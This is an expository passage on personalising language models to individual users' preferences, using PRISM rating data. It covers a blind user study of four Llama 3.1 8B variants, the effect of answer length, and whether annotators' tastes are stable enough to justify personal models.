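Kirk and colleagues ran the best test with real users. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. The researchers tested four models without telling participants which was which. They used PRISM ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, one on everyone's ratings pooled and one that also learned a short code for each participant. The third model received a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was the original Llama model.

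| Model | First answer chosen as best | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Original | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Pooled training produced most of the improvement. Individual codes added another 3.3 points, a gain of borderline statistical significance. After a full conversation, the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often they ranked first.

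Length explains part of the ranking. The odds that a participant chose an answer were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the model with individual codes kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. Individual training therefore seems to have taught the model something besides writing longer answers.

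The study is a weak test of whether a model can learn individual tastes for length. The original PRISM models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, so participants had little chance to reveal a taste for long answers. The equal averages in the table also can't show whether the individual codes led to shorter answers for the people who prefer them.

A model that knows more about a user doesn't always write an answer she prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers written with or without access to personal information about them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer written with access 38.7% of the time and the one written without it 41.9% of the time. Under instructions to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic scoring won't reliably detect such failures. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM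 Personalization* (2026), several reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The paper concludes that the user an answer is written for should ideally be the one to judge it.

### Whether unstable tastes deserve a personal model

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising models. An annotator may have chosen a detailed answer because of how someone worded the question that day, and a personal model would then keep giving her detailed answers for no good reason. They report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar items she rated, though this figure is inflated because some of those items had different answers.

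Unstable judgements are a reason for caution about personalising, but majority labels come from the same judgements, so using them instead doesn't avoid the problem. Some preferences are also more stable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. Pulling estimates towards the average, as Raj does, limits the error from random changes of mind, but it can't remove a consistent effect of wording or order.

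PRISM-X gives the reply some further support. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the same PRISM ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues criticise, and the people who gave those ratings preferred the resulting models two years later. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may agree readily with their own words, and 46.8% edited the text when given the chance. The success of pooled training is evidence that participants share stable preferences, while only the small extra gain from individual codes is evidence about whether they also differ in stable ways.

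The evidence favours a visible length setting over a preference inferred from old labels. A user whose mood or purpose changes can change the setting at once, whereas a mistaken inference may persist without her knowing. A developer who still wants to infer length could estimate how each annotator's preference varies with length, wait a few weeks, and offer her correct answers at three lengths: the one predicted for her, the one that suits the average annotator, and the one predicted for someone else. If she doesn't choose her own predicted length more often than the average one, her personal model has no advantage over a single policy.
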